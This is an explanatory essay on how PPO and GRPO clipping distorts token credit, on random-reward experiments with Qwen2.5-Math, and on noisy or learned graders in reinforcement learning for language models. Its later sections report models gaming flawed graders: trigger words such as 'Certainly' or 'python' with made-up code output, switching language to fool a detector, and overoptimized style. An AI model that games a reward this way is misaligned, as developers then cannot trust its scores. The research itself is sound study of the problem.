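PPO's clipping rule is supposed to resist movement away from the sampling policy. Schulman and colleagues chose the minimum of the two terms to make the objective a pessimistic estimate. The objective leaves out a change in the ratio that would improve it, but includes one that would make it worse. If the rule dropped every token outside the limits, whatever the sign of its weight, G's average gradient in the example would be zero, and the step's probability would stay wherever an overly large update had left it.

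In the example, the pull also lasts only while G is above 0.6. At 0.6, the ratios are exactly 1.2 and 0.8. Below that, clipping stops and the average gradient is positive again. With small enough steps, repeated updates on this batch would therefore settle at 0.6, still above the starting value of 0.5.

The next batch starts from the new policy, with all ratios reset to 1. Suppose that on each batch, training follows the exact average gradient in small steps until it maximizes the clipped objective, with the sampling policy's success rate as the baseline. Clipping then slows the rise in the probability of G but doesn't reverse it. The probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 0.891 over four batches, and continues towards 1.

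In this idealized run, G can't reach 0.625 during the first batch, because the updates stop pushing it up at 0.6. A real run can overshoot in two ways. An update that begins inside the limits may be large enough to end outside them, since clipping depends only on the ratio before the update. Updates at other prefixes can also move G through the shared parameters, and clipping at G's own prefix doesn't prevent this. If several updates remain in the batch after an overshoot, they undo part of the progress, but if none remain, no progress is lost.

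Limiting how far the policy moves also helps keep credit accurate, because the token-level objective credits a step according to how the older policy would have continued, and this becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Zheng and colleagues treat clipping as a way to keep the first-order approximation valid. A developer who clips accepts a bias that pulls steps back towards the sampling policy in order to limit the bias from outdated credit, which could be in any direction.

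Experiments support the claim that training needs some limit when it reuses samples. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

| Clipping limit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 |

The negative score comes largely from one task, on which the policy trained without clipping did much worse than random. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on the 30-billion-parameter model, removing clipping made training collapse early with either two or four updates per batch. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO became unstable on Countdown when they removed clipping and kept the ratios. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, stayed stable without clipping for the 300 steps they ran. They attribute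 this stability to its smaller updates.

The two papers report conflicting results for training with one update per batch, where clipping never acts. Zheng and colleagues found it very stable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO improved at first but collapsed during an 800-step run, which they blame on the lack of any limit on how far the policy moves. The set-ups differ in several ways, and one difference may matter here. Zheng and colleagues corrected for the mismatch between their two programs, while the ratio in Zhang and colleagues' runs stayed at 1 and so corrected for nothing. Zheng and colleagues' own runs also collapsed without that correction.

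This evidence shows that training without a limit on how far the policy moves can fail, and that PPO's rule imposes such a limit with little computation. It doesn't show that the particular bias in G's credit is useful. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses random rewards to study how clipping changes the variety of a model's answers. It notes that plain REINFORCE would avoid the clipping bias, but describes REINFORCE as less stable and less sample-efficient.

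### Rare steps reach the limit sooner

The limit applies to a ratio of probabilities, so how far a token's probability can rise depends on its starting value. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With a limit of 0.2, the first token's probability is capped at 0.012. The second token's cap would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never removes its credit for a success. The same is true of any token with a starting probability above $1/1.2\approx0.83$.

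The next table adds the lower limit and shows how far a token's logit must move to reach each limit if the other logits stay the same.

| Probability at sampling | Successes drop out above | Rise in logit needed | Failures drop out below | Fall in logit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
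| 0.90 | Never | – | 0.72 | 1.25 |

A single success also moves the logit of a token with probability 0.01 almost ten times as far as that of a token with probability 0.9, because the update contains the factor $1-p$. A rare good step therefore has less room to rise before it is clipped and reaches that limit sooner.

Past the cap, a rare token's credit can reverse, just as G's did. Suppose the model picks G only 1% of the time, with the same success rates as before, so that its overall success rate is 10.3%. If G's probability has risen to 1.25%, the true gradient on its logit is $+0.0037$, but the clipped one is $-0.0007$. The average update then pushes the better opening back down, after its probability has risen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

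Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a poor measure of how far a policy has moved. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, far past any usual limit, but has gained less than a tenth of a percentage point. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has lost 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.808 is just inside the limit. The total variation at a prefix is half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over tokens sampled from the older policy. Clipping uses the ratio of only one such token, so it estimates the policy's movement from a single sample.

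Software mismatch also affects rare tokens most. When Qi and colleagues compared the two programs' probabilities for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical parameters, the ratios fluctuated strongly for low-probability tokens, while the total variation stayed much steadier. If the code clips on the full ratio, rounding errors alone can push a rare token past a clipping limit.

Measurements from training runs suggest that clipping mostly affects low-probability tokens. *DAPO* reports that the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Xi and colleagues found that tokens with very high or very low ratios mostly had low probabilities, and concluded that limits of 0.8 and 1.2 exclude most rare tokens with positive weights. These figures don't measure how many of the affected tokens were good steps. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) objects that clipping suppresses every token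 above the limit, whether or not it was valuable exploration. Clipping also removes the gradient from rare tokens that appeared in a lucky success but contributed nothing to it.

Clipping can still distort the credit of a common good step, because the step's alternatives are rare and can reach their lower limits. When one token's logit rises, the probabilities of all the others shrink by the same factor. Suppose the model picked G 90% of the time at sampling, and G's probability has since risen to 0.93. G's ratio is only 1.03, but the alternative, B, has fallen from 0.10 to 0.07, a ratio of 0.7. Clipping then removes B's failures from the gradient but keeps its occasional successes. The true gradient on G's logit is $+0.020$, but the clipped one is $-0.002$. If B never succeeded, the sign would not flip, because only the attempts with G would remain, and their average weight is positive.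 *DAPO*'s statement that clipping does not constrain a token with probability 0.9 is therefore true of that token's own attempts, but not always of its total credit.

As with G, the cap applies to one batch at a time. A good step that starts at probability 0.01 and rises by the full 20% on every batch needs 22 batches to pass 0.5. *DAPO* uses an upper limit of 0.28 so that rare tokens can gain more probability per batch, which reduces the count to 16. These are the fastest possible rises if no update overshoots the cap, and they assume that the step appears in every batch.

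A ratio measured over a longer stretch of text needs a different clipping limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a limit meant for single tokens would clip almost everything if applied to the product of ratios over a whole answer. The gradient would then vanish, and neither good nor bad steps would receive credit. Methods that use one ratio for each answer or turn avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which stays close to 1 and needs its own limit.

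## What experiments show about clipping bias

In the running example, clipping turned a good step's credit negative once the step's probability had risen past the limit. It is hard to tell from ordinary training runs how much this matters, because the reward also changes the policy. Random rewards remove this difficulty. If a coin flip sets each answer's reward, every step has the same expected reward, so all advantages and the true gradient are zero.

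Assigning rewards by coin flip also rules out most of the other biases. GRPO's weights are then as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the answer contains. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation or the answer's length leaves their average at zero, and an optimizer that rescales the gradient treats positive and negative updates of equal size alike. Clipping treats them differently because whether it drops a token depends on the sign of the token's weight. A change that recurs in the same direction across many runs would therefore be evidence of clipping bias.

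A change in one run would not show that clipping is biased, since random pushes can add up to a large change. Suppose a model writes code in 65% of its answers, and noise is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of doing so by 2. The share ends at either 93% or 20%, with an average of 57%. Noise can thus produce large gains in single runs without any average push towards code.

### Coin-flip rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

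Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 with probability one half. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models.

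Much of the improvement coincided with the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers already contained code, though it couldn't run any of it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, producing roughly half of the reported gain.

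Some of the 21.4 points may also reflect the low starting score, because training may have partly made up for a bad prompt. Without any training, the same model reached 64.4% when Shao and colleagues made it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, and 68.8% when they put meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized evaluations, and they list *Spurious Rewards* among the papers with discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. A bad prompt still doesn't explain why uninformative updates would raise the score.

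### Removing the clipping

Shao and colleagues made eight updates from each batch of answers, so clipping could act on the last seven. They disabled clipping by deleting it from the loss, using a larger portion of the batch per update, or sampling fewer answers. The last two methods leave one update per batch, so all ratios stay at 1 and clipping has no effect. With clipping, the model consistently improved, wrote more code, and gave its own tokens higher probabilities, but the researchers found no gain on average when clipping was disabled.

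The runs with clipping removed from the loss varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance. The runs with one update per batch stayed within a narrow range, but those with enlarged updates made only an eighth as many updates from the same number of answers, so their narrow range may be due to less training as well as the absence of clipping.

The first version of the paper left the mechanism to future work, while the February 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation. The appendix derives this bias for random rewards, showing that the average push is zero within the clipping limits and that clipping pulls every token outside them back towards its old probability. It isn't obvious why this would make the model write more code.

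Clipping exerts an uneven pull. Suppose a model opens with code 85% of the time and with prose 15% of the time, both are equally good, and the weights are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. With clipping limits of 0.2, the probability ratio for prose leaves the permitted range when the probability of code falls below 82% or rises above 88%.

| Probability of code | Change in code's logit to get there | What clipping drops | Average push on code's logit |
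|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 0.82 | −0.22 | Rewards for prose | +0.074 |
| Just above 0.88 | +0.26 | Penalties for prose | −0.053 |

A random drop in the more likely option's probability meets earlier and stronger resistance than a random rise, so that option should become even more likely over many batches.

One of Shao and colleagues' own results fits this account poorly. When they set rewards to 1 with a probability of only 0.001, the model still eventually improved by a similar amount. Groups had 16 answers, so only about 1.6% of groups contained a reward, or about one group in each batch of 64 prompts, and all other groups had zero weight. Clipping takes effect only after an earlier update has moved the policy, and in most of those batches almost no earlier update could have moved it, apart from any momentum left over in the optimizer.

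### Disagreement over the cause

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to compare algorithms on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the mean of the other answers as the baseline, and under REBEL, a regression-based method. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, but GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. In a bandit with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, as expected from the table above, while REINFORCE had no such tendency.

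Oertell and colleagues attribute the results with random rewards to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. Normalization cannot give updates from random rewards an average direction, but it can make them noisier. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.5 for coin-flip rewards, so its weights are roughly twice as large as RLOO's. Comparing GRPO with RLOO therefore doesn't separate the effect of clipping from the effect of larger random steps, and larger random steps could explain why different seeds gave opposite results.

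In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same learning rate, group size and clipping limit as Shao and colleagues, but found nearly the opposite.

| Study | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Consistent gains | No gain on average, a few lucky runs |
| Oertell and colleagues | Up or down, depending on the seed | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) |
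| Chen, Li and colleagues | Accuracy can decline | Accuracy often improves |

The studies differ in software and prompts, and this model is very sensitive to prompts. Chen, Li and colleagues prompted the model to put its final answer in a box.

They also report that GRPO training generally clips less than 1% of tokens. In their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, the share never exceeded 0.2% and averaged about 0.1%, or about four tokens in a 4,096-token answer. But this average understates how often clipping affects tokens where the model had a real choice. If only one token in ten involved a real choice, and clipping fell only on those, it would affect 1% of them.

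Chen, Li and colleagues calculate from the measured rate that the unclipped objective is, on average, at least 17 times as large in absolute value as the part that upper clipping removes. They conclude that clipping bias supplies no meaningful learning signal.

The bound doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero. If a push one-seventeenth the size of the noise always had the same direction, it would be two standard errors above zero after about $4\times17^2\approx1{,}200$ answers, slightly more than the 1,024 in one of Shao and colleagues' batches. The real push may be much smaller than the bound allows, or its direction may vary. Their training runs are better evidence, because the model often improved without clipping.

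### Which models improve, and how much is luck

Chen, Li and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 unclipped steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved too in early training on AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains.

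They explain the pattern by how often random rewards mislabel answers. In a group of $G$ answers, $n$ of them right, they define the damage as the total weight that the right answers would have received from a correct grader, minus the total they receive from the coin flips. (The weights here are rewards minus the group mean.) Its average and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad \text{Var}(\text{damage})=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

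For 16 answers, the average damage falls from 4 when 8 are right to 1.75 when 14 are right. This drop explains why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. The average damage equals the total weight that a correct grader would have given the right answers, which is smaller for a strong model. Right answers therefore receive a total weight of zero on average, however strong the model is.

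*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested that explanation by holding the answers fixed. The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pre-training and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to arithmetic problems, and both checkpoints then trained on each set with identical random rewards. The researchers ran each combination 16 times. The scores are percentages.

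| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Best final score | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | +0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | +4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | +2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | +13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the answers cannot fully explain the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* attributes the difference to ability that the model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

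The second row also shows how much the results depend on luck. Its best run gained 66.5 points, and all 16 runs together gained 72, so the other 15 averaged about 0.4 points each. The gains in the last row are more widespread, but even there a positive mean need not come from a biased update, because a model that starts at 13.5% can rise much further than it can fall.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a checkpoint from later in the same stage, using 32 seeds per condition. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random updates evidently help only if the prompt leads the model to produce something useful, which the updates can then strengthen by chance.

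Memorized test questions could also explain the Qwen results. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy graders, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can fill in the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of the text, while Llama3.1-8B can do so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* introduced a generator of new arithmetic problems to avoid memorization, and found that only accurate rewards gave steady gains beyond what the original model could do. Some runs in the OLMo experiments improved even though those experiments also used newly generated problems, so memorization cannot explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* finds that results like these depend on whether the model can already solve the task within several attempts.

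*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the change in accuracy as an open question. The experiments show that GRPO can change a model substantially when the rewards contain no information, but they don't show that clipping causes most of the change in accuracy.

### What each limit does to entropy

The effect of clipping on *entropy*, the spread of a model's choices, is better established. Entropy is zero when the model always picks the same token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In random-reward runs by Chen, Li and colleagues, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

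Park and colleagues worked out how much each limit contributes. Let $H$ be the entropy at a prefix, and give each token $a$ the number $q(a)=\pi(a)\left(\log\pi(a)+H\right)$. With random rewards and a small update, the change in entropy is proportional to

$$P_{\text{low}}\left(\mathbb{E}[q]-\mathbb{E}[q\mid\text{low}]\right)-P_{\text{high}}\left(\mathbb{E}[q]-\mathbb{E}[q\mid\text{high}]\right)$$

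Here $P_{\text{low}}$ is the probability of sampling a token whose ratio is below the lower limit, and $\mathbb{E}[q\mid\text{low}]$ is the average of $q$ over such tokens. The terms for the upper limit are defined the same way. For two options with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, $q$ is $+0.22$ for the common one and $-0.22$ for the rare one, and its average weighted by probability is $0.15$. If the clipped tokens are rare, both brackets are positive, so the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it.

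A rare token past the upper limit keeps only its penalties and becomes rarer, while one past the lower limit keeps only its rewards and recovers. If clipping fell mostly on common tokens, the signs of its effects on entropy could reverse. Park and colleagues therefore say their result depends on trained language models putting most of their probability on a few tokens. The measurements in *DAPO* and *BAPO* show that clipped tokens are mostly rare.

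The formula assumes separate logits at every prefix and answers of equal length, but Park and colleagues also report experiments on mathematics with ordinary rewards. By changing the two clipping limits, they controlled entropy, kept it from collapsing, and raised the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

Park and colleagues disagree with Chen, Li and colleagues about how entropy affects accuracy under random rewards. Park and colleagues regard falling entropy as the consistent cause of the improvements, but in Chen, Li and colleagues' runs, accuracy also rose while entropy was rising. Concentrating on the most likely answers helps only if those answers are usually right, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when Chen, Li and colleagues trained it with clipping on harder problems.

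Entropy changes even without clipping. Chen, Li and colleagues analyse a simplified update for a choice between two options. They find that random rewards without clipping lower the expected entropy if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it otherwise. The size of the random steps causes this change, not their average direction, so even a change in entropy that appears in every run doesn't prove that the gradient is biased.

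### Rules that keep more of the gradient

Several methods change the clipping rule so that fewer good steps lose their credit. The next table applies them to the worked clipping example, where the probability of opening G has risen from 0.5 to 0.625 since sampling. In this example, the standard rule drops G's successes and B's failures.

| Rule | Successes of G | Failures of B | Average gradient on G's logit |
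|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | Keep | Keep | +0.070 |
| Standard, both limits 0.2 | Drop | Drop | −0.053 |
| DAPO, upper limit 0.28 | Keep | Drop | +0.018 |
| CISPO, ratio capped at 1.2 | Keep, ratio 1.2 | Keep | +0.069 |
| Klear-Reasoner | Keep, ratio 1.2 | Keep, ratio 0.8 | +0.071 |
| CE-GPPO, half strength | Keep half | Keep half | +0.009 |

*DAPO* widens only the upper clipping limit. The change was a response to groups of answers becoming nearly identical, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. In the example, the wider limit restores the gradient's correct sign but only a quarter of its true size, and the sign reverses again once G passes 0.64.

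CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, caps the ratio but never removes a token's gradient. *Klear-Reasoner* keeps the standard rule where that rule leaves a gradient and otherwise replaces the ratio with the limit. CE-GPPO generalizes this by multiplying the restored gradients by adjustable factors. In the example, G's credit becomes negative again if both factors are below about 0.43.

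*BAPO* instead moves both clipping limits during training until tokens with positive weights contribute a chosen share of the update. Raising the upper limit restores updates from successes such as G's. Raising the lower limit drops more penalties, including those on bad steps whose probability has started to fall. The share is measured over the whole batch, so reaching the target doesn't guarantee the right sign for any particular step.

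The reported gains are weak evidence about token credit. *DAPO* added its changes to GRPO one at a time. The higher clipping limit raised the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38, while all the changes together raised it from 30 to 50. MiniMax reported that CISPO matched DAPO's score in half as many training steps. *Klear-Reasoner*'s headline scores come from a full recipe that includes supervised training on long solutions. All of these rules also change entropy or the size of the updates, and Park and colleagues showed that moving a clipping limit changes entropy even when the reward contains no information.

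Varying the two clipping limits separately could help distinguish the effects of credit and entropy on learning. Widening the upper limit and tightening the lower one both raise entropy, but they have opposite effects on a good step whose probability is rising. If the lower limit is 0.1 instead of 0.2, clipping already drops B's failures when G's probability has risen only to 0.57, and the gradient on G's logit falls from $0.074$ to $0.018$. If a run with a wider upper limit learned faster than one with a tighter lower limit at the same entropy, better credit would be a likely reason.

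CISPO would also allow a cleaner version of the random-reward test. Its cap does not depend on the sign of the weight, so its average update under random rewards is zero, but it can make as many updates per batch as the standard rule. The test would compare many runs of each rule, all starting from the same Qwen2.5-Math model. If the share of answers with code rose consistently under standard clipping but changed in no consistent direction under CISPO, clipping bias would be the likely cause. If both rules gave similar results, the explanation would have to be accumulated noise and what the model could already do.

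## When a learned reward misjudges whole answers

Unlike the coin-flip rewards in those experiments, learned rewards depend on what the model wrote, but they can be wrong. Developers use them when no program can check an answer. A *reward model* is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that its score predicts which answer people would prefer. A *judge* is a language model that grades an answer, often with access to a reference solution. Both usually give one score to the finished trajectory.

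With a fixed grader, as noted earlier, REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected *learned* score, so each step receives credit for its effect on that score. Let $R$ be the reward the developer wants and $\xi$ the grader's error, so that the learned score is

$$\tilde R=R+\xi$$

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the advantage splits in the same way:

$$\tilde A(s,a)=A(s,a)+A_\xi(s,a),\qquad A_\xi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\xi\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[\xi\mid s]$$

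The credit error of a step is therefore the advantage the step would have if the error were the only reward. A grader that adds 0.2 to every answer's score causes no credit error, because the 0.2 cancels like a baseline. As with a critic's errors, a grader's error biases the gradient only if its average differs between the choices at a prefix. Otherwise it can only add noise. Summed over all prefixes, the biases equal $\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}[\xi]$, so training raises the grader's average error as readily as the quality of the answers.

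### Graders with fixed error rates

Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability $f_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $f_-$, whatever else the answer contains. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average score is then a straight-line function of the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R]=f_++\kappa R,\qquad \kappa=1-f_+-f_-$$

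Averaging over everything the model might write after a step gives $\tilde Q=f_++\kappa Q$. The constant cancels between the choices at a prefix, which leaves

$$\tilde A(s,a)=\kappa\,A(s,a)$$

Every step keeps the sign of its credit as long as $\kappa$ is positive. In most of their tests with artificial noise, Cai and colleagues set $f_+$ to 10% and $f_-$ to 20%, so $\kappa=0.7$. At those rates, opening G in the running example scores 0.38 on average and opening B scores 0.17, and their advantages shrink from $\pm0.15$ to $\pm0.105$. It now takes 86 visits to G, instead of 43, for its average weight to be two standard errors above zero.

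When rewards are coin flips, $\kappa=0$. When $\kappa$ is negative, wrong answers get higher rewards on average than right ones, and all credit changes sign. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of GRPO and find that its success rate rises towards 1 when $\kappa$ is positive and falls towards 0 when it is negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on new problems improved when $\kappa$ was positive and got worse when it was negative.

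GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the grader's errors change. In large groups, each prompt's gradient is multiplied by the ratio of $\kappa$ to the standard deviation of the noisy scores.

| False positives | False negatives | Multiplier at 1% success | Multiplier at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| 30% | 0 | 1.52 | 8.40 |
| 0 | 30% | 8.40 | 1.52 |

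Both noisy graders have $\kappa=0.7$, but false positives do far more harm than false negatives on prompts the model rarely solves, because they obscure the few real successes. False negatives do more harm once the model is nearly always right. This difference may explain a result from Rad and colleagues, quoted in *Checking the Checkers*. On tasks the model usually failed, accuracy at $\kappa=0.3$ reached 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 for a clean grader.

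Models also learned despite many random errors in other experiments. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The model's average validation reward stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses, and Plesner et al. do not claim a general threshold.

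*Checking the Checkers* describes a harsher test, in which researchers reversed the rewards of all answers to 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. On a reversed question, every step's credit has the wrong sign. A habit that helps equally on all questions gains credit on 60% of them and loses it on 40%, which leaves a fifth of the credit it would get without the reversals. A step useful only on a reversed question would lose probability on average. The model's progress must have come largely from habits that help across many questions.

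Weaker credit can still lower the final result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although $\kappa=0.4$ predicts only slower learning. In another study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed number of passes and penalized drift from the original model. Noise shrinks the reward's gradient but not the penalty's, so the policy settles closer to where it started.

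### When a step makes failures look better

Now suppose that B leads to long, confident solutions whose mistakes are hard to spot. The grader gives 1 to right answers and 0 to failures after G, but 0.5 to failures after B. The average scores are

$$\tilde Q(\text{G})=0.4,\qquad \tilde Q(\text{B})=0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$$

The learned reward averages 0.475 over both openings, so G has a learned advantage of $-0.075$. Its true advantage is $+0.15$, so its credit error is $-0.225$. Training therefore penalizes the better opening on average, even without clipping, length division or stale samples. After about 171 visits to G, its average weight is two standard errors below zero, and more data makes the wrong sign more certain.

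The sign depends on how highly the learned reward scores the failures. If it gives them a score of $u$, B averages $0.1+0.9u$, which exceeds 0.4 when $u$ is above one third.

| Score of failures after B | Average score after B | Learned advantage of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | +0.06 |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.075 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.30 |

A grader that makes more errors can do less harm. If it gave 0.5 to every failed answer, G would average 0.70 and B 0.55, so G would keep half of its true advantage. Failed answers would average 0.5 under this grader, but they average only 0.3 in the case where G loses, because failures after G still score 0 there.

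The gap between learned and true reward also grows during training. As probability shifts from G to B, the expected score rises from 0.475 towards 0.55, while the true success rate falls from 25% towards 10%. The grader's error rate rises too, although the grader has not changed, because a larger share of the failures comes from B.

### Triggers, plateaus and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add several decimal numbers. A program could check the answers exactly, so the researchers could add chosen errors to its verdicts and still measure true accuracy. With no added errors, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

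| Error added to the grader | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips 20% or 50% of verdicts on right or wrong answers at random | Slower learning, usually similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right value | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising early |
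| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The two words had different effects because they came with different behaviour. The model put "Certainly" in front of ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. When it used "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger, computed before training. Frequent triggers led to collapse when this value was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear. A rare trigger gains slowly, so the model may stop using it before it becomes common.

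The decomposition also explains the plateau. Once nearly every answer contains "Certainly", nearly all of them score 1. No step can then change the score, so good and bad arithmetic both receive zero credit, and the learned reward no longer penalizes or reinforces good steps.

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong values the grader accepted, so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo. The wider range had rewarded overestimates and underestimates alike, while the narrower one rewarded only one of them. As in the example with G and B, the difference in the grader's error between the choices mattered more than its overall error rate.

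False negatives can misdirect credit too. One grader rejected all answers in English, including correct ones. Qwen learned to write in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Neither habit made the arithmetic more accurate, but each had a positive learned advantage. After a long delay, both models could then improve at the task itself.

Cai and colleagues used a grader whose false-negative rate depended on the answer's format. It rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in all of them. At those rates, a format with the lower rejection rate earns a higher average score whenever the model's accuracy in it is more than 47% of its accuracy in a format with the higher rate. A model could therefore raise its score by switching to a format in which it is right half as often. After training with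 this grader, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. Two corrections for noisy rewards raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

It is unclear whether the format preference caused that fall. One of the corrections gives accepted answers the weight $f_-$ and rejected answers the weight $f_--1$. Both weights equal $\tilde R-(1-f_-)$, so this is plain REINFORCE with a baseline of $1-f_-$. The other subtracts $f_+$ from the score and divides by $\kappa$, which is equivalent to using a different baseline and a higher learning rate for the reward. If each correction uses one pair of rates for all answers, neither can remove a preference for a format, and the gains must come from something else. Cai and colleagues apply the corrected weights directly, without the usual group normalization, which would cancel the corrections. That change or the different baselines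 may explain the gains.

### Which features learned rewards favour

Judges often give credit for the appearance of a solution. According to *Checking the Checkers*, generic opening phrases or single symbols in place of an answer fooled judges built on models from 2024 at very different rates. They fooled o1 6.0% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6%, but Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. Judges can also accept a bare claim that the answer is correct, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) note in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*

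Style can account for much of the reward gained in training. In one experiment reviewed in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers trained a policy with a reward model that scores single steps, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the answers. Judges can differ in how they favour style, and some graders err mainly by rejecting right answers. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model, rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

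*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) lists a bias towards length among the common problems of training on human preferences. Even a small bonus for length can reverse a step's credit. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 for every 100 tokens, and a digression makes an answer 500 tokens longer while lowering its chance of success by 5 percentage points. The digression gains 0.10 from its length and loses 0.05 from its errors, so training favours it. This would happen even if the training code did not divide by length, because the bias is part of the score.

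*Checking the Checkers* also reports that a weak judge's errors became more common during training on a medical task graded against a list of criteria. Early in training, 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met were wrongly credited, and later 65% were. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another study, policies trained with judges that reason before grading learned to write answers that were also overrated by the separate judge used as the standard. Those answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A second judge is therefore a poor check if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

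Researchers call this *overoptimization*, meaning that the learned score keeps rising after the true quality has stopped improving. The problem predates the current methods. Egashira and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) derived scaling laws for it in models trained on human preferences.

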